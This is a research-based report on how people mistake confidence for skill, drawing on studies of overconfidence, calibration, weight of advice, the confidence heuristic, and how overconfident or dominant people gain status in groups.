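# Confidence Without Skill: How Signs of Competence Replace Expertise, and What This Does to Trust in Advice

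## What separates earned confidence from performed confidence?

Confidence is how sure a person is, or appears to be, of a judgment or of their own ability. Skill is the ability to do a task well, and the evidence for it is results that others can check. The two often go together, since practice tends to build both, but either can exist without the other. The difference matters most when one person relies on another's judgment, as a patient does with a doctor, a saver with a fund manager, or a car owner with a mechanic. In this report, the adviser is the person who gives the judgment, and the advice seeker is the person who must decide how far to rely on it.

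An advice seeker usually cannot judge the adviser's skill, often even after taking the advice. *The Economics of Advice* (Emons and Lenhard, 2023) gives the example of a shopper choosing between a racing, a touring and a city bike. The dealer recommends the city bike. After riding it for a year, the shopper knows how well it suits them, but not whether the touring bike would have suited them better. Economists call such advice a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it.

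Buyers can be equally unable to judge more serious purchases. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a Swiss experiment in which one patient, who needed no dental work, visited 180 dentists. Fifty of them recommended treatment, and the researchers counted all fifty recommendations as fraud. There is some support for this, since dentists recommended needless work more often when they thought the patient had low socioeconomic status, which should not affect honest misdiagnoses. Still, a few of the fifty may simply have been wrong. An ordinary patient could not have told whether a recommendation was fraudulent, mistaken or sound.

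People notice an adviser's confidence within a sentence or two, in the tone, the speed of the answer and the absence of "maybe". They cannot see the adviser's skill, so they use confidence as a stand-in for it, a shortcut that psychologists call the confidence heuristic.

### Three sources of one tone

A mechanic listens to a car for ten seconds and says that a wheel bearing has gone. She has heard that noise hundreds of times, and each time she took the wheel off and found out within the hour whether she was right. Her confidence is earned because it rests on practice and feedback. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, sets out two conditions for trusting expert intuition. The surroundings must be predictable enough to learn from, and the person must have had the chance to learn them. Kahneman and Klein agreed on this although they came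 from rival schools, one known for cataloguing the errors of intuition and the other for studying its successes. Kahneman later turned the conditions into two questions that anyone can ask about a professional, and he thought many professionals pass easily.

Kahneman and Klein use the case of a financial analyst who is good at judging whether a company will do well. A client asks the analyst whether the company's shares are cheap. The questions sound alike, but a share price already reflects what other investors know, so skill at judging companies does not carry over to judging prices. An analyst who doesn't notice the difference may answer with the same assurance. This is sincere overconfidence, because the analyst believes the answer but lacks the skill to support it. Kahneman and Klein add that both professionals and observers have trouble telling where a professional's expertise ends.

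Performed confidence is showing others more confidence than one privately has. An estate agent who thinks a house has an even chance of selling by spring, but tells the owner it certainly will, is performing confidence. Advisers have a reason to keep quiet about their doubts. Kahneman, in a passage posted as *Kahneman on risks from excess confidence and optimism* (2024), observed that people expect a real expert to display high confidence, and that people and firms reward misleading certainty more than truth-telling.

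The mechanic, the analyst and the agent would sound much the same to a stranger. They differ in whether a record supports their claim and whether they believe it, but the stranger can observe neither. Looking for signs of nerves does not help much, because the analyst believes the claim and the agent has probably said the same thing to many owners. In *Don’t Blink! The Hazards of Confidence*, Kahneman (2011) advises believing experts who admit uncertainty but not taking high confidence at face value. This rule is sensible, but followed strictly it also discounts the mechanic, whose confidence is earned.

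Confidence can be both earned and performed. It is earned if the speaker's record supports it, and performed if what they say differs from what they think. For example, a surgeon whose operations succeed 95% of the time may privately feel only 80% sure of success but tell the patient "95%". She is performing confidence she doesn't feel, even though her record supports the figure.

Even a good public record does not guarantee that people will read it correctly. Heck and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 tournament chess players, who had played in tournaments for 18.8 years on average. Chess players have a public Elo rating, which officials recompute from their results. On average, the players put their true ability 89 points above their rating. Under the Elo formula, a player 89 points stronger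 than an opponent should score about five points in every eight games, so the typical respondent in effect expected to outscore players with the same rating.

### Three forms of overconfidence

Overconfidence is confidence greater than a person's accuracy or ability supports. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that researchers had long grouped under that word. A student who thinks she got five questions right on a ten-question quiz, but got three, has overestimated herself. If she thinks she got the top score, but half the class beat her, she has overplaced herself. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is true. When older experiments asked people for a range that they were 90% sure contained an answer, such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contained it less than half the time. A student who is certain she failed, but in fact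 passed, is also overprecise.

One might expect a cocky person to make all three errors together. Moore and Healy tested this on 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University, who each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, six of them easy, six medium and six hard. Before and after each quiz the students spread their probability over the eleven possible scores, for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. A scoring rule paid them most for an honest report. These are the averages just after a quiz, before anyone had seen the answers:

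| Quiz | Actual score | Score students believed they had | Error about own score | Error in ranking against another student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

The last column adjusts for real differences between the two students, so a plus sign means that people placed themselves too high. On hard quizzes, the students overestimated their own scores but thought they had done worse than other people. On easy quizzes, both errors reversed. Eighteen rounds of full feedback did not improve the students' estimates of their scores.

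Moore and Healy explain misplaced confidence without appealing to vanity. People know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, and the less they know, the more they rely on what they expected beforehand. Their estimate is w × (prior expectation) + (1 − w) × (evidence from taking the quiz), where w lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for other people than for oneself. Suppose a student expects a score of 5 before a quiz, with w at 0.1 for herself and 0.3 for others. The quiz is hard and everyone scores 1. She guesses 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 for herself and 1.5 + 0.7 = 2.2 for the others, so she overestimates her score but ranks herself last, although everyone tied. If everyone scores 9 instead, she guesses 8.6 for herself and 7.8 for the others, so she underestimates her score but ranks herself first.

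An adviser facing a hard question can overrate the accuracy of their own answer and still sincerely think that colleagues would do better. A modest remark like "there are better people than me on this" is therefore poor evidence that the adviser has the right amount of doubt about the answer.

Overprecision, by contrast, appeared at every level of difficulty. Students who were in effect 90% sure of a range of scores were right 73.1% of the time. Moore and Healy admit that their theory does little to explain why. They also call the experiment illustrative, which seems fair for 82 people answering trivia. The theory leaves out motives such as wanting to look good, and it does not settle the separate dispute over the Dunning-Kruger effect, the claim that the least able overrate themselves most. But of the three errors, advice seekers meet overprecision most directly, because "I'm 90% sure" is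 a statement about precision.

### Calibration, and two advisers

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Of the claims a well-calibrated adviser makes with 70% confidence, about 70% turn out to be true.

Suppose two equally skilled advisers each make 20 forecasts and get 12 right. Adviser A says "90%" each time, and adviser B says "60%". Since 60% of the forecasts were right, B is calibrated and A is overconfident by 30 percentage points. But A sounds better, so a client who hears one forecast from each will probably go with A.

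After 20 forecasts, the client would have very strong evidence against A, because an adviser who really was right 90% of the time would get 12 or fewer right about four times in 10,000. Three forecasts are far too few. A has a 22% chance of getting all three right, which would make the "90%" look deserved, and even a true 90% adviser would miss at least one 27% of the time. Few people consult the same adviser 20 times on questions with clear answers, and fewer write down what the adviser said.

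B has a weakness too. Saying "60%" every time is accurate on average, but it doesn't show the client which forecasts are more reliable. Suppose another adviser is also right on 12 of 20, but says "70%" on ten forecasts and gets seven right, then says "50%" on the other ten and gets five right. This adviser is as well calibrated as B and more useful, because the client can act on the 70% forecasts and look for more information on the rest. Psychologists call this ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones discrimination, and it is separate from calibration. An adviser who said "99%" and "80%" for the same two groups would be far too confident but would still separate them correctly, and a client who knew the habit could adjust the numbers down.

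People tend to be poorly calibrated but still have some discrimination. The students in Moore and Healy's study were too sure overall, but those who gave wider ranges for their own scores did tend to be further off (a correlation of 0.54). So confidence has some value as a signal, and "I'm certain" usually means more than "I think so" when both come from the same person. But an advice seeker can be misled by comparing one adviser's "90%" with another's "60%" as if both used the same scale.

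### Measuring how far people follow advice

To find out what confidence does to an advice seeker, researchers need a number for how much someone relied on a piece of advice. The usual method is the judge-advisor system, which Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, trace to the psychologists Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley in 1995. A participant makes a first estimate of some quantity, then sees an estimate that somebody else made independently, then gives a final estimate, which may or may not differ from the first. Researchers then calculate the weight of advice:

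weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice measures how far a participant moves from their first answer toward the adviser's. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, 0.5 means they split the difference, and 1 means they adopted it outright. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) uses the example of guessing what year the Suez Canal opened. The participant says 1905 and the adviser says 1830. If the participant then moves to 1880, the weight is (1880 − 1905) ÷ (1830 − 1905), or 0.33. The canal opened in 1869, so a weight of 0.48 would have given the correct answer.

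Yaniv put 15 such questions to 30 undergraduates and paid a bonus for accurate final answers. The advice came from a pool of guesses by similar students, so it was on average about as good as the participants' own first guesses, and a weight near 0.5 would have been reasonable. Participants gave it a mean weight of 0.27. Even that cut the average error from 56.2 years to 44.8. Yaniv's explanation for the low weight is that people can inspect the reasons behind their own opinion but not the adviser's. If that is right, it also suggests that clients who cannot see an adviser's reasons will look for something else to go on, such as confidence.

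Later work puts the typical weight somewhat higher. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and got 0.39, though publication bias may have raised this slightly. The weight was 0.32 when experimenters' descriptions of the adviser suggested poor advice, 0.37 when they were neutral and 0.48 when they suggested good advice. Bailey and colleagues conclude that perceived quality, and not actual accuracy, uniquely predicted how far people moved toward the advice. Their conclusion about accuracy deserves some caution, because they could score accuracy for only 35% of their results and so left it out of the analysis that compared predictors side by side. Taken alone, accuracy did predict the weight. People also respond to accuracy when they can see it. Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger paired participants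 with a good or a poor adviser and showed them the right answers as they went along. The good adviser's weight averaged 0.52 and the poor one's 0.26, according to *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (2022).

The average weight people give to advice can hide quite different behaviour. If one person ignores the advice and another adopts it fully, the mean is 0.5 even though neither compromised. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) therefore models the choice in two stages. People first decide whether to decline, adopt or compromise, and those who compromise then decide how far to move. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) applied a model of this kind to over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies more people declined than compromised.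 Researchers also normally record a weight of 0 when someone moves away from the advice, the same as if that person had ignored it.

For this question, the largest gap in the evidence is in what participants see of the adviser. In 111 of the 129 samples that Bailey and colleagues pooled, adviser and participant dealt with each other only through a computer, and few of the studies had data on how confident the adviser was. Most of this evidence therefore concerns a number on a screen, with no voice or face. An experimenter can easily test the effect of stated confidence by showing two groups the same estimate, telling one group that the adviser is 90% sure and the other that the adviser is 60% sure, and comparing how much weight each group gives the estimate. If the advisers are equally skilled, any extra weight from the first group comes from the higher stated confidence alone.

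## Why do people take confidence as a sign of skill?

Giving extra weight to the adviser who says "90%" is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose that half the advisers in some trade are skilled, and that 80% of the skilled ones sound sure of themselves, against 40% of the unskilled. Out of 100 advisers, 40 skilled and 20 unskilled ones will sound sure. A client who hears a sure voice is therefore listening to a skilled adviser 40 times out of 60:

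P(skilled | sounds sure) = (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3

Before the adviser spoke, the client could only have put the chance that the adviser was skilled at 1/2. By the same calculation, an adviser who sounds hesitant has a 1/4 chance of being skilled. A client who knows nothing else about the two advisers therefore does well to choose the one who sounds confident.

The cue works only because skilled and unskilled advisers sound sure at different rates. Unskilled advisers can close that gap by learning to sound sure more often, while everything else stays the same:

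| Unskilled advisers who sound sure | Chance that a sure adviser is skilled | Chance that a hesitant adviser is skilled |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 67% | 25% |
| 60% | 57% | 33% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 44% | 100% |

When 80% of unskilled advisers sound sure, the same share as skilled advisers, confidence doesn't help a client judge skill. Above 80%, it misleads. If every unskilled adviser sounds sure, only skilled advisers admit doubt, so the client should pick a hesitant one.

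Confidence is also a weaker sign of skill where skill is rare. If one adviser in ten is skilled, and 80% of skilled advisers and 40% of unskilled ones sound confident, then only 18% of confident-sounding advisers are skilled. Clients cannot look up these percentages, so they may keep trusting confidence long after it has stopped being a useful sign of skill.

### Shared interests

*The Confidence Heuristic* (1995), by J. P. Thomas and R. G. McFadyen, shows when listeners can rely on a speaker's confidence. The paper uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people do. Thomas and McFadyen considered two people who want the same outcome and can talk freely, but whose information differs in quality. They assumed that people express confidence in proportion to how sure their information makes them, and that listeners find more confident statements more persuasive.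 They proved that, under these assumptions, the two people will reliably settle on the choice that is best for both.

*The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two friends, Ava and Ben, who are choosing between a Thai and an Italian restaurant. Both would enjoy the Thai food more, but only Ava has heard reports of the two places. She sounds surer, so Ben goes along with her, and they both eat well even if she never explains her reasons.

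An invented example shows why it works to defer to whoever is surer. Ava is 90% sure that the Thai restaurant is better, while Ben, on a vague memory, is 55% sure of the Italian one. If their evidence is independent and neither had a prior leaning, they should combine it by multiplying the odds, which gives 9 × (45 ÷ 55), or about 7.4 to 1 in favour of the Thai restaurant. With two options, the combined odds always favour the surer person's choice, so Ben gets the right answer by deferring. He has no reason to exaggerate, because if he said "95%", they would go to the Italian restaurant and he would eat the worse meal too.

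He would have a reason if his brother owned the Italian restaurant. Pulford and colleagues point out that this is also why a used-car dealer who assures buyers that a car is good for another five years will persuade few of them, even though the dealer knows more about the car than they do.

Shared interests remove people's motive to exaggerate their confidence, but they don't prevent sincere overconfidence. If Ben honestly feels 95% sure of a vague memory, he will still lead them both to the wrong restaurant. Thomas and McFadyen's result depends on people knowing how good their own information is and being willing to say so.

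### Testing the theory on pairs

Their paper was purely theoretical. Pulford and colleagues published the first experiments on the whole chain from knowledge to confidence to persuasion. In the first experiment, 28 pairs of students looked at the same nine photographs of faces. Each student had a composite picture of a suspect, like those police make from a witness's description, which their partner could not see. In the rounds that counted, one partner's composite closely resembled one of the nine faces (the target), and the other's resembled none. The partners talked for up to two minutes, and each wrote down a choice. Each earned 40p if both chose the target, 20p if they agreed on a wrong face, and nothing if they disagreed.

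The better-informed partner's view prevailed in 61% of rounds and the other partner's in 32%. The partners disagreed in the remaining 7%. In a pilot study, people who worked alone with the poor composites picked the target 7% of the time. After talking to a better-informed partner, they picked it 60% of the time.

The researchers thought that faces gave people too much to discuss, such as ears and eyebrows, so they switched to asking which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. That question leaves little to discuss except how sure each person feels. The better-informed partner now prevailed in 86% of rounds and the other in 8%. A third experiment gave almost the same figures (85% and 10%), whether partners sat face to face or typed messages from separate rooms, so listeners evidently did not need to see a face or hear a voice. Timing was part of the signal, because the better-informed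 partner proposed an answer first in 73% of rounds.

These effects are large, but the experiments do not isolate the effect of confidence. The partner with better evidence also had better reasons to give, and Pulford and colleagues asked people how sure they were only after the conversation, when the partners had already influenced each other. The experiments do show that pairs with a common goal usually find out which of them knows more, and can do so in a few typed words.

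Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman (2025), in *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions*, used the same shapes but set the partners' interests against each other. If both partners chose the right shape, each could win £30. If only one did, that person could win £60 and the other £10 or nothing. The better-informed partner could now profit by misleading the other.

Better-informed players still opened with the right answer in 63% of rounds and with a wrong one in only 6%. In the other 31%, they waited for their partner to suggest something, which made them look less sure than they were. Most attempts at deception therefore involved hiding confidence rather than inflating it.

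Suspicion also caused errors, as the partner still wrote down the wrong answer about one time in five when the better-informed player had told the truth from the start. Even so, the less-informed players ended up right 74% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Conflicting interests therefore made the signal less reliable, but it was still useful. *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking* (Woo, 2025) describes a similar result from an experiment by Watson and Morgan, in which people followed advice significantly less when they were competing with the adviser than when they were cooperating.

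Most paid advisers share some of their clients' interests, but not all of them. A financial adviser wants clients to do well, because happy clients stay, but also wants to be hired.

### Two advisers and 24 stocks

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) tested how people interpret confidence that is unrelated to skill. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who had each judged how likely various stocks were to rise. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the extreme adviser was overconfident.

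To keep accuracy equal, Price and Stone had both advisers lean the same way on every stock. When the moderate adviser gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the overconfident one gave it 80% (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013, *Cheap talk and credibility*). Both were right about the direction of 18 of the 24 stocks, and the students saw how the stocks turned out. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser (Wake Forest University, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*). They also thought this adviser was more knowledgeable, and in the third experiment the adviser's confidence raised their estimate of how many stocks the adviser had called correctly.

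That last finding is the strongest evidence that the students were making an error, since the two advisers had made the same number of correct calls. The hiring choice by itself is easier to defend, because a client who only wants to know whether to buy would have got identical answers from both advisers. The difference would matter to a client deciding how much to stake, because they would risk more after hearing "80%" than "65%".

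People can also make this error innocently, by counting how often each adviser comes closer to the outcome. Suppose, to simplify, that the moderate adviser says "75%" every time and the extreme one says "90%". The extreme adviser comes closer on the 18 stocks where both are right, and the moderate one on the six where both are wrong. A student who watches the results come in one at a time therefore sees the extreme adviser do better three times out of four. But the extreme adviser's larger errors on those six stocks outweigh the small advantages on the other 18. The average squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.21 for the extreme adviser and 0.19 for the moderate one, where lower is better. Price and Stone raise the possibility that students liked the extreme adviser's forecasts because they were easier to tell apart.

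### A shortcut or a presumption?

Price and Stone concluded that people use a confidence heuristic, assuming that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. They did not know at the time that Thomas and McFadyen had already used the name for a slightly different idea, a rule that serves both parties well under stated conditions. The heuristic Price and Stone described is a habit that people follow even in situations where it does not help them.

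On one account, this habit is an effortless shortcut, and people may take it even when the adviser's record is in front of them.

Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues proposed another account, the presumption of calibration, which Tenney (2011) describes in *The Social Consequences of Self Knowledge*. Without evidence either way, people presume that speakers know what they do and do not know, so they find confident speakers persuasive. Once they can compare a speaker's confidence with that speaker's accuracy, they drop the presumption, and high confidence persuades them only if the speaker's confidence has matched the facts. On this view, people treat speakers much as the client in the Bayesian example treats advisers, and they are ready to revise their judgments.

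When nobody knows the adviser's record, both accounts predict that a confident adviser will have more influence. Sah and colleagues confirmed this with a cleaner test than the pairs experiments, because they set confidence and accuracy separately. Participants guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. They then saw an estimate from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body, along with how sure the adviser was, which averaged 95% for some advisers and 30% for others. Among the 131 participants who never learned whether their adviser was right, the accuracy of the advice made no difference, but the weight of advice was 0.93 for the sure advisers and 0.60 for the unsure ones.

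Both figures are well above the average of 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found, probably because the adviser had seen a better picture. The difference between the two figures is the effect of stated confidence alone.

To separate the two accounts, researchers have to show people the adviser's record. If the presumption account is right, confidence should stop helping advisers who turn out to be wrong, and could hurt them. If people are using a shortcut, confident advisers should keep an advantage even after mistakes. Findings on witness testimony favour the presumption account. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found that an error damaged a confident witness's credibility more than a hesitant one's.

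Price and Stone's result looks like evidence that people use confidence as a shortcut for judging skill, because their students saw the outcomes and still preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues give several reasons for caution. The students apparently had no money at stake, so they may not have paid close attention to the record. The advisers were right and wrong on the same stocks, so the students could not tell them apart by counting correct forecasts. And a difference of 15 percentage points may have been too small for the students to notice that one adviser was badly calibrated.

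Another test would be to change what people believe about the adviser's motives. Someone who presumes that the adviser's confidence is calibrated, and therefore honest, should stop relying on it after learning that the adviser earns a bonus for sounding sure. Someone who responds to the tone by habit would still be swayed. Distracting people might also help tell the two apart, because it should disrupt a reasoned inference but not a habitual response. This test is weaker because, as Sah and colleagues note, the initial presumption may itself be intuitive.

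If confidence is an effortless shortcut, it ought to appeal least to people who like to think things through, but the results so far conflict. In Price and Stone's third experiment, students who enjoyed thinking hard seemed to prefer the overconfident adviser more than others did, contrary to this prediction. Pulford and colleagues measured the same trait in two of their experiments and found that it had no bearing on who persuaded whom. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The effect of reflective thinking disappeared when the situation itself was fairly certain. This suggests that some people consider how sure anyone could be about a question and mark down advisers who claim to be surer.

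Both accounts may be partly right. In the weight-guessing study, participants who did not know how accurate a confident adviser was gave the adviser an average credibility rating of 3.54. Others, who could see that the same adviser was always correct, gave a rating of 4.41. The first group had more doubts, yet they moved about as far toward the adviser's estimates (0.89 against 0.84, a difference that could easily be chance). Sah and colleagues suggest that the ratings reflect deliberate judgment and the estimates a more automatic response. A simpler reading is that participants doubted the adviser but had nothing better to go on, having seen only a face.

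### How well confidence tracks accuracy

How much harm either habit does depends on how closely confidence follows accuracy outside the theory. The pilot studies that Pulford and colleagues ran are a useful place to look, because people made their judgments alone, with nobody to impress. The table gives the share of choices that hit the target and the average confidence across all choices, right and wrong, worked out from the published figures:

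| Task | Evidence | Chose the target | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (nine options) | Strong | 73% | about 64% |
| Faces (nine options) | Weak | 7% | about 37% |
| Shapes (two options) | Strong | 91% | about 86% |
| Shapes (two options) | Weak | 53% | about 74% |

In both tasks, people were more confident when they had better evidence, so a listener who deferred to the more confident person would usually have chosen well. But confidence varied much less than accuracy. In the shapes task, people with strong evidence were right 38 percentage points more often than people with weak evidence, but only about 12 points more confident. If the ratings are read as probabilities, people with strong evidence were slightly underconfident, while people with weak evidence felt about 74% sure despite performing at about chance.

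These numbers also come from a favourable setting. The experimenters decided who got good evidence on each round, so differences in confidence came mostly from differences in evidence. Outside the laboratory, one adviser may sound surer than another because of temperament. There was a trace of this even in the third pairs experiment, where more dominant people persuaded their partners more often when they had weak evidence. When people had strong evidence, none of the measured personality traits predicted how often they persuaded their partners.

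Reviews disagree about how strong the link between confidence and accuracy is. Sah and colleagues conclude that the two often go together, but that the relationship can be weak or absent. Haran and Weisel (2025), in *Trust is a two-way street*, call it "weak to nonexistent", citing 2018 work by Hertz and colleagues. Neither review formally pools results, and no single figure could cover every kind of question. Moore and Healy's students did show a clear link, but they were judging their own quiz scores, on which they had direct evidence.

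Confidence is a poor guide to skill in forecasting share prices. In *The dynamics of overconfidence*, Deaves, Lüders and Schröder (2005) found that the stock market forecasters they studied were "egregiously overconfident" as a group. Expertise does not reliably help either. Yates, McDaniel and Brown compared undergraduate and graduate finance students partly to explain why earlier forecasts of share prices had been so poor, and why naive forecasters had sometimes beaten sophisticated ones. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition would lead us to expect this, since share prices are too unpredictable for forecasters to learn much from them.

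A bold stock forecast may reflect the forecaster's temperament more than the stock's prospects. Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, in *Confidence, Overconfidence, and Exposure in Financial Market Decisions*, had 402 Americans forecast real share prices before the outcomes were known, and found that confident and overconfident participants were more inclined to commit to strong opinions. A client choosing between a bold and a cautious forecaster would then be choosing largely by temperament.

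## Does unjustified confidence win status and influence?

A client who picks the bolder of two forecasters rewards confidence once, but a group can reward it for much longer by giving a confident member status, which means respect and influence. Group members hear each other's voices and often see each other's work, so they learn more about each other than a client can learn from a forecast on a screen. Even so, most of the evidence suggests that they often don't notice when somebody's confidence exceeds their ability.

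The central work, *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (Anderson, Brion, Moore and Kennedy, 2012), reports six studies. The first four test whether and how overconfidence brings status. The last two suggest that wanting status makes people overconfident.

### Pairs, teams and false feedback

In Study 1, 38 pairs of people placed cities on a map. Each person first worked alone and judged how they ranked against others, and the researchers compared that judgment with the person's score. The partners then worked together and rated each other's competence. People who had overestimated their rank were rated as more competent, with a correlation of 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Actual ability had a correlation of 0.39 with rated competence.

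If the scores follow bell curves, the more overconfident of two randomly chosen participants would get the higher rating about 62% of the time, and the more able one about 63% of the time. Both figures are rough. With only 76 people, the true correlation for overconfidence could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.54, so the two figures may be this close only by chance.

It's easy to read too much into this result. Suppose partners arrive at a rating by adding 0.4 × the confidence they see to 0.4 × the skill they see, with both on a ten-point scale:

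| Person | Own view of their skill | Actual skill | Partner's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able and sure | 8 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Able and modest | 5 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Average and sure | 8 | 5 | 5.2 |
| Average and realistic | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

In this invented example, overconfidence predicts ratings among people of equal skill, as it did in Study 1. Partners reward all confidence at the same rate, whether or not skill supports it, so they don't prefer the unjustified kind. They rate the overconfident person above an equally skilled realist, the same as a modest expert, and below an expert whose confidence matches their skill.

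Pairs who meet once have little time to learn how much the other person really knows, so Study 2 followed 243 MBA students who worked in teams over seven weeks. The researchers gave them a list of names, events and works and asked which ones they knew. Some entries, such as "Bonnie Prince Lorenzo", were made up. Students who claimed to know more of the made-up entries gained higher status among their teammates.

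Nobody can know about a prince who never lived, so every claim to know about him is unsupported, whatever the student's real knowledge. But the measure can't separate sincere overconfidence from pretence, because a student who misremembers and a student who wants to look well read tick the same box. The study also can't show that overconfidence caused the higher status, because an outgoing student might overclaim and also win people over in some other way.

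To establish whether overconfidence causes higher status, researchers have to change people's confidence without changing their skill. Study 3 did this in 40 pairs by giving some people false feedback about their performance that kept them overconfident, and giving others feedback that corrected their inflated view of themselves. The people who stayed overconfident gained more status.

This is the best causal evidence of the four studies, because an outgoing temperament cannot explain a difference that the experimenters created. However, the feedback moved only one of the groups, and that group moved downwards. People who have just learned that they did worse than they thought may go quiet for a while, as much because they are disappointed as because they now judge themselves more accurately. So the experiment shows more directly that losing overconfidence lowers status than that gaining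 it raises status. The experiment was also small. Even with 40 people in each condition, it would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, which is fairly large for social psychology.

### What observers see

Study 4 looked at what overconfident people do that impresses others. It used the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model. In this model, observers judge a trait like competence, which they do not perceive directly, by combining observations of behaviour that is loosely connected to it, much as a lens gathers scattered light.

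Dinner guests, for example, might guess how well their host cooks from the sharpness of the knives and the length of the cookbook shelf. If good cooks keep sharper knives than bad cooks but own no more books, only the knives are a useful cue, and a guest who is impressed by the books will judge badly. Researchers who use the model therefore measure both cue validity, which is how closely a cue correlates with the real trait, and cue utilisation, which is how closely it correlates with the observer's judgment.

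Anderson and colleagues included both real skill and overconfidence in their lens analysis, so they could ask which of the two observers were picking up. Observers gave higher competence ratings to people who talked more, used a confident and factual tone, offered more information and answers, and seemed calm and relaxed. Mayoral, Ronay and Oostrom (2024), in *Overconfidence and the Pursuit of High-Status Positions*, summarise this work together with two later papers, and their list also includes more direct eye contact and better use of gestures.

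Overconfident people displayed the behaviours that observers read as competence. None of those behaviours had a statistically significant link with real skill.

A few invented numbers show how this can mislead a whole room. If the cues are unrelated to each other and observers use nothing else, the correlation between a trait and the ratings is the sum, over the cues, of validity × utilisation:

| Cue | Link with rated competence | Link with overconfidence | Link with skill |
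|---|---|---|---|
| Talks more | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Firm, factual tone | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Calm manner | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The sum is 0.20 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.38 for overconfidence and 0.05 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.09 for skill. Observers in this example agree with each other and apply sensible-looking standards consistently, yet their ratings are about four times as strongly related to overconfidence as to skill.

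Offering more information about a problem, one of the real cues, is a weaker sign of skill than it seems. The number of contributions doesn't show whether they were right, and overconfident people have less reason to hold back doubtful ones.

A behaviour can be linked to skill even if a study finds no significant correlation between them. In a sample the size of Study 1's, a true correlation of 0.2 would reach significance only about four times in ten. Students at one university also differ less in ability than, say, qualified and unqualified electricians, and a narrow range of ability makes any link with behaviour harder to find. Real ability did affect observers' ratings in Study 1, which would hardly have happened if they could see only these cues. The partners on the map task probably noticed something else, such as whether a suggested location made sense.

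Speaking first was a useful sign in Pulford and colleagues' pairs because the experimenters had given one partner better evidence. In a group of students with similar evidence, who speaks first depends more on personality.

### Dominant people and the first answer

In *Why do dominant personalities attain influence in face-to-face groups?*, Anderson and Kilduff (2009) had already found something similar in people with dominant personalities, who tend to be assertive and to want influence over others. The researchers observed people working on tasks in groups. Fellow members, outside observers and research staff all rated the more dominant people as more competent, even after the researchers controlled for actual ability. The researchers also counted behaviours that signal competence. Dominant people showed more of them, and these behaviours predicted how competent their peers thought they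 were.

Scientific American's *Confidence Wins over Smarts* describes an exercise in which groups of college students had 45 minutes to lay the groundwork for a business. Afterwards, the students rated those who spoke more as the smartest. Yet the leaders' average score on the SAT, the American university entrance test, was the same as everyone else's.

Another exercise used maths problems, whose answers are easy to check. Press accounts of the results seem to conflict. Scientific American reported that the talkative students gave more wrong answers than quieter ones, but Anderson, quoted in Management Issues' *Survival of the loudest*, said that the two groups were equally competent. The most dominant quarter gave answers 63% of the time and the least dominant quarter 36%.

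Both accounts can be true. Suppose everyone's answers are right 60% of the time and the group faces ten problems. A dominant member offers 6.3 answers on average, of which 3.8 are right and 2.5 wrong. A quiet member offers 3.6, of which 2.2 are right and 1.4 wrong. Someone who remembers only the correct answers will honestly think the dominant member is better at maths.

Anderson and Kilduff found that on 94% of the problems, the group settled on the first answer anyone suggested. Whoever spoke first therefore had most of the influence, and the group rarely compared answers.

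Dominance differs from overconfidence, and the 2009 study left open whether dominant people feel surer or only talk more. Belotelova and Martin (2025), in *Confidence does not equal competence*, tested this with people working alone. In the first study, 143 undergraduates guessed 480 times which of two birds would appear next on a screen and rated their confidence in each guess from 1 to 10. One bird was more common, at ratios from 60:40 to 90:10, and in half the blocks the balance switched partway through. A questionnaire of 16 true-or-false statements measured dominance.

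More dominant students were more confident (a correlation of 0.25) but no more accurate. If anything, they did slightly worse, though the correlation of −0.14 could easily be due to chance. Belotelova and Martin repeated the study with 140 adults aged 18 to 77, half of them women. The link between dominance and confidence was stronger this time (0.39), and the link with accuracy was practically zero (−0.01). Dominance still predicted confidence after the researchers controlled for extraversion.

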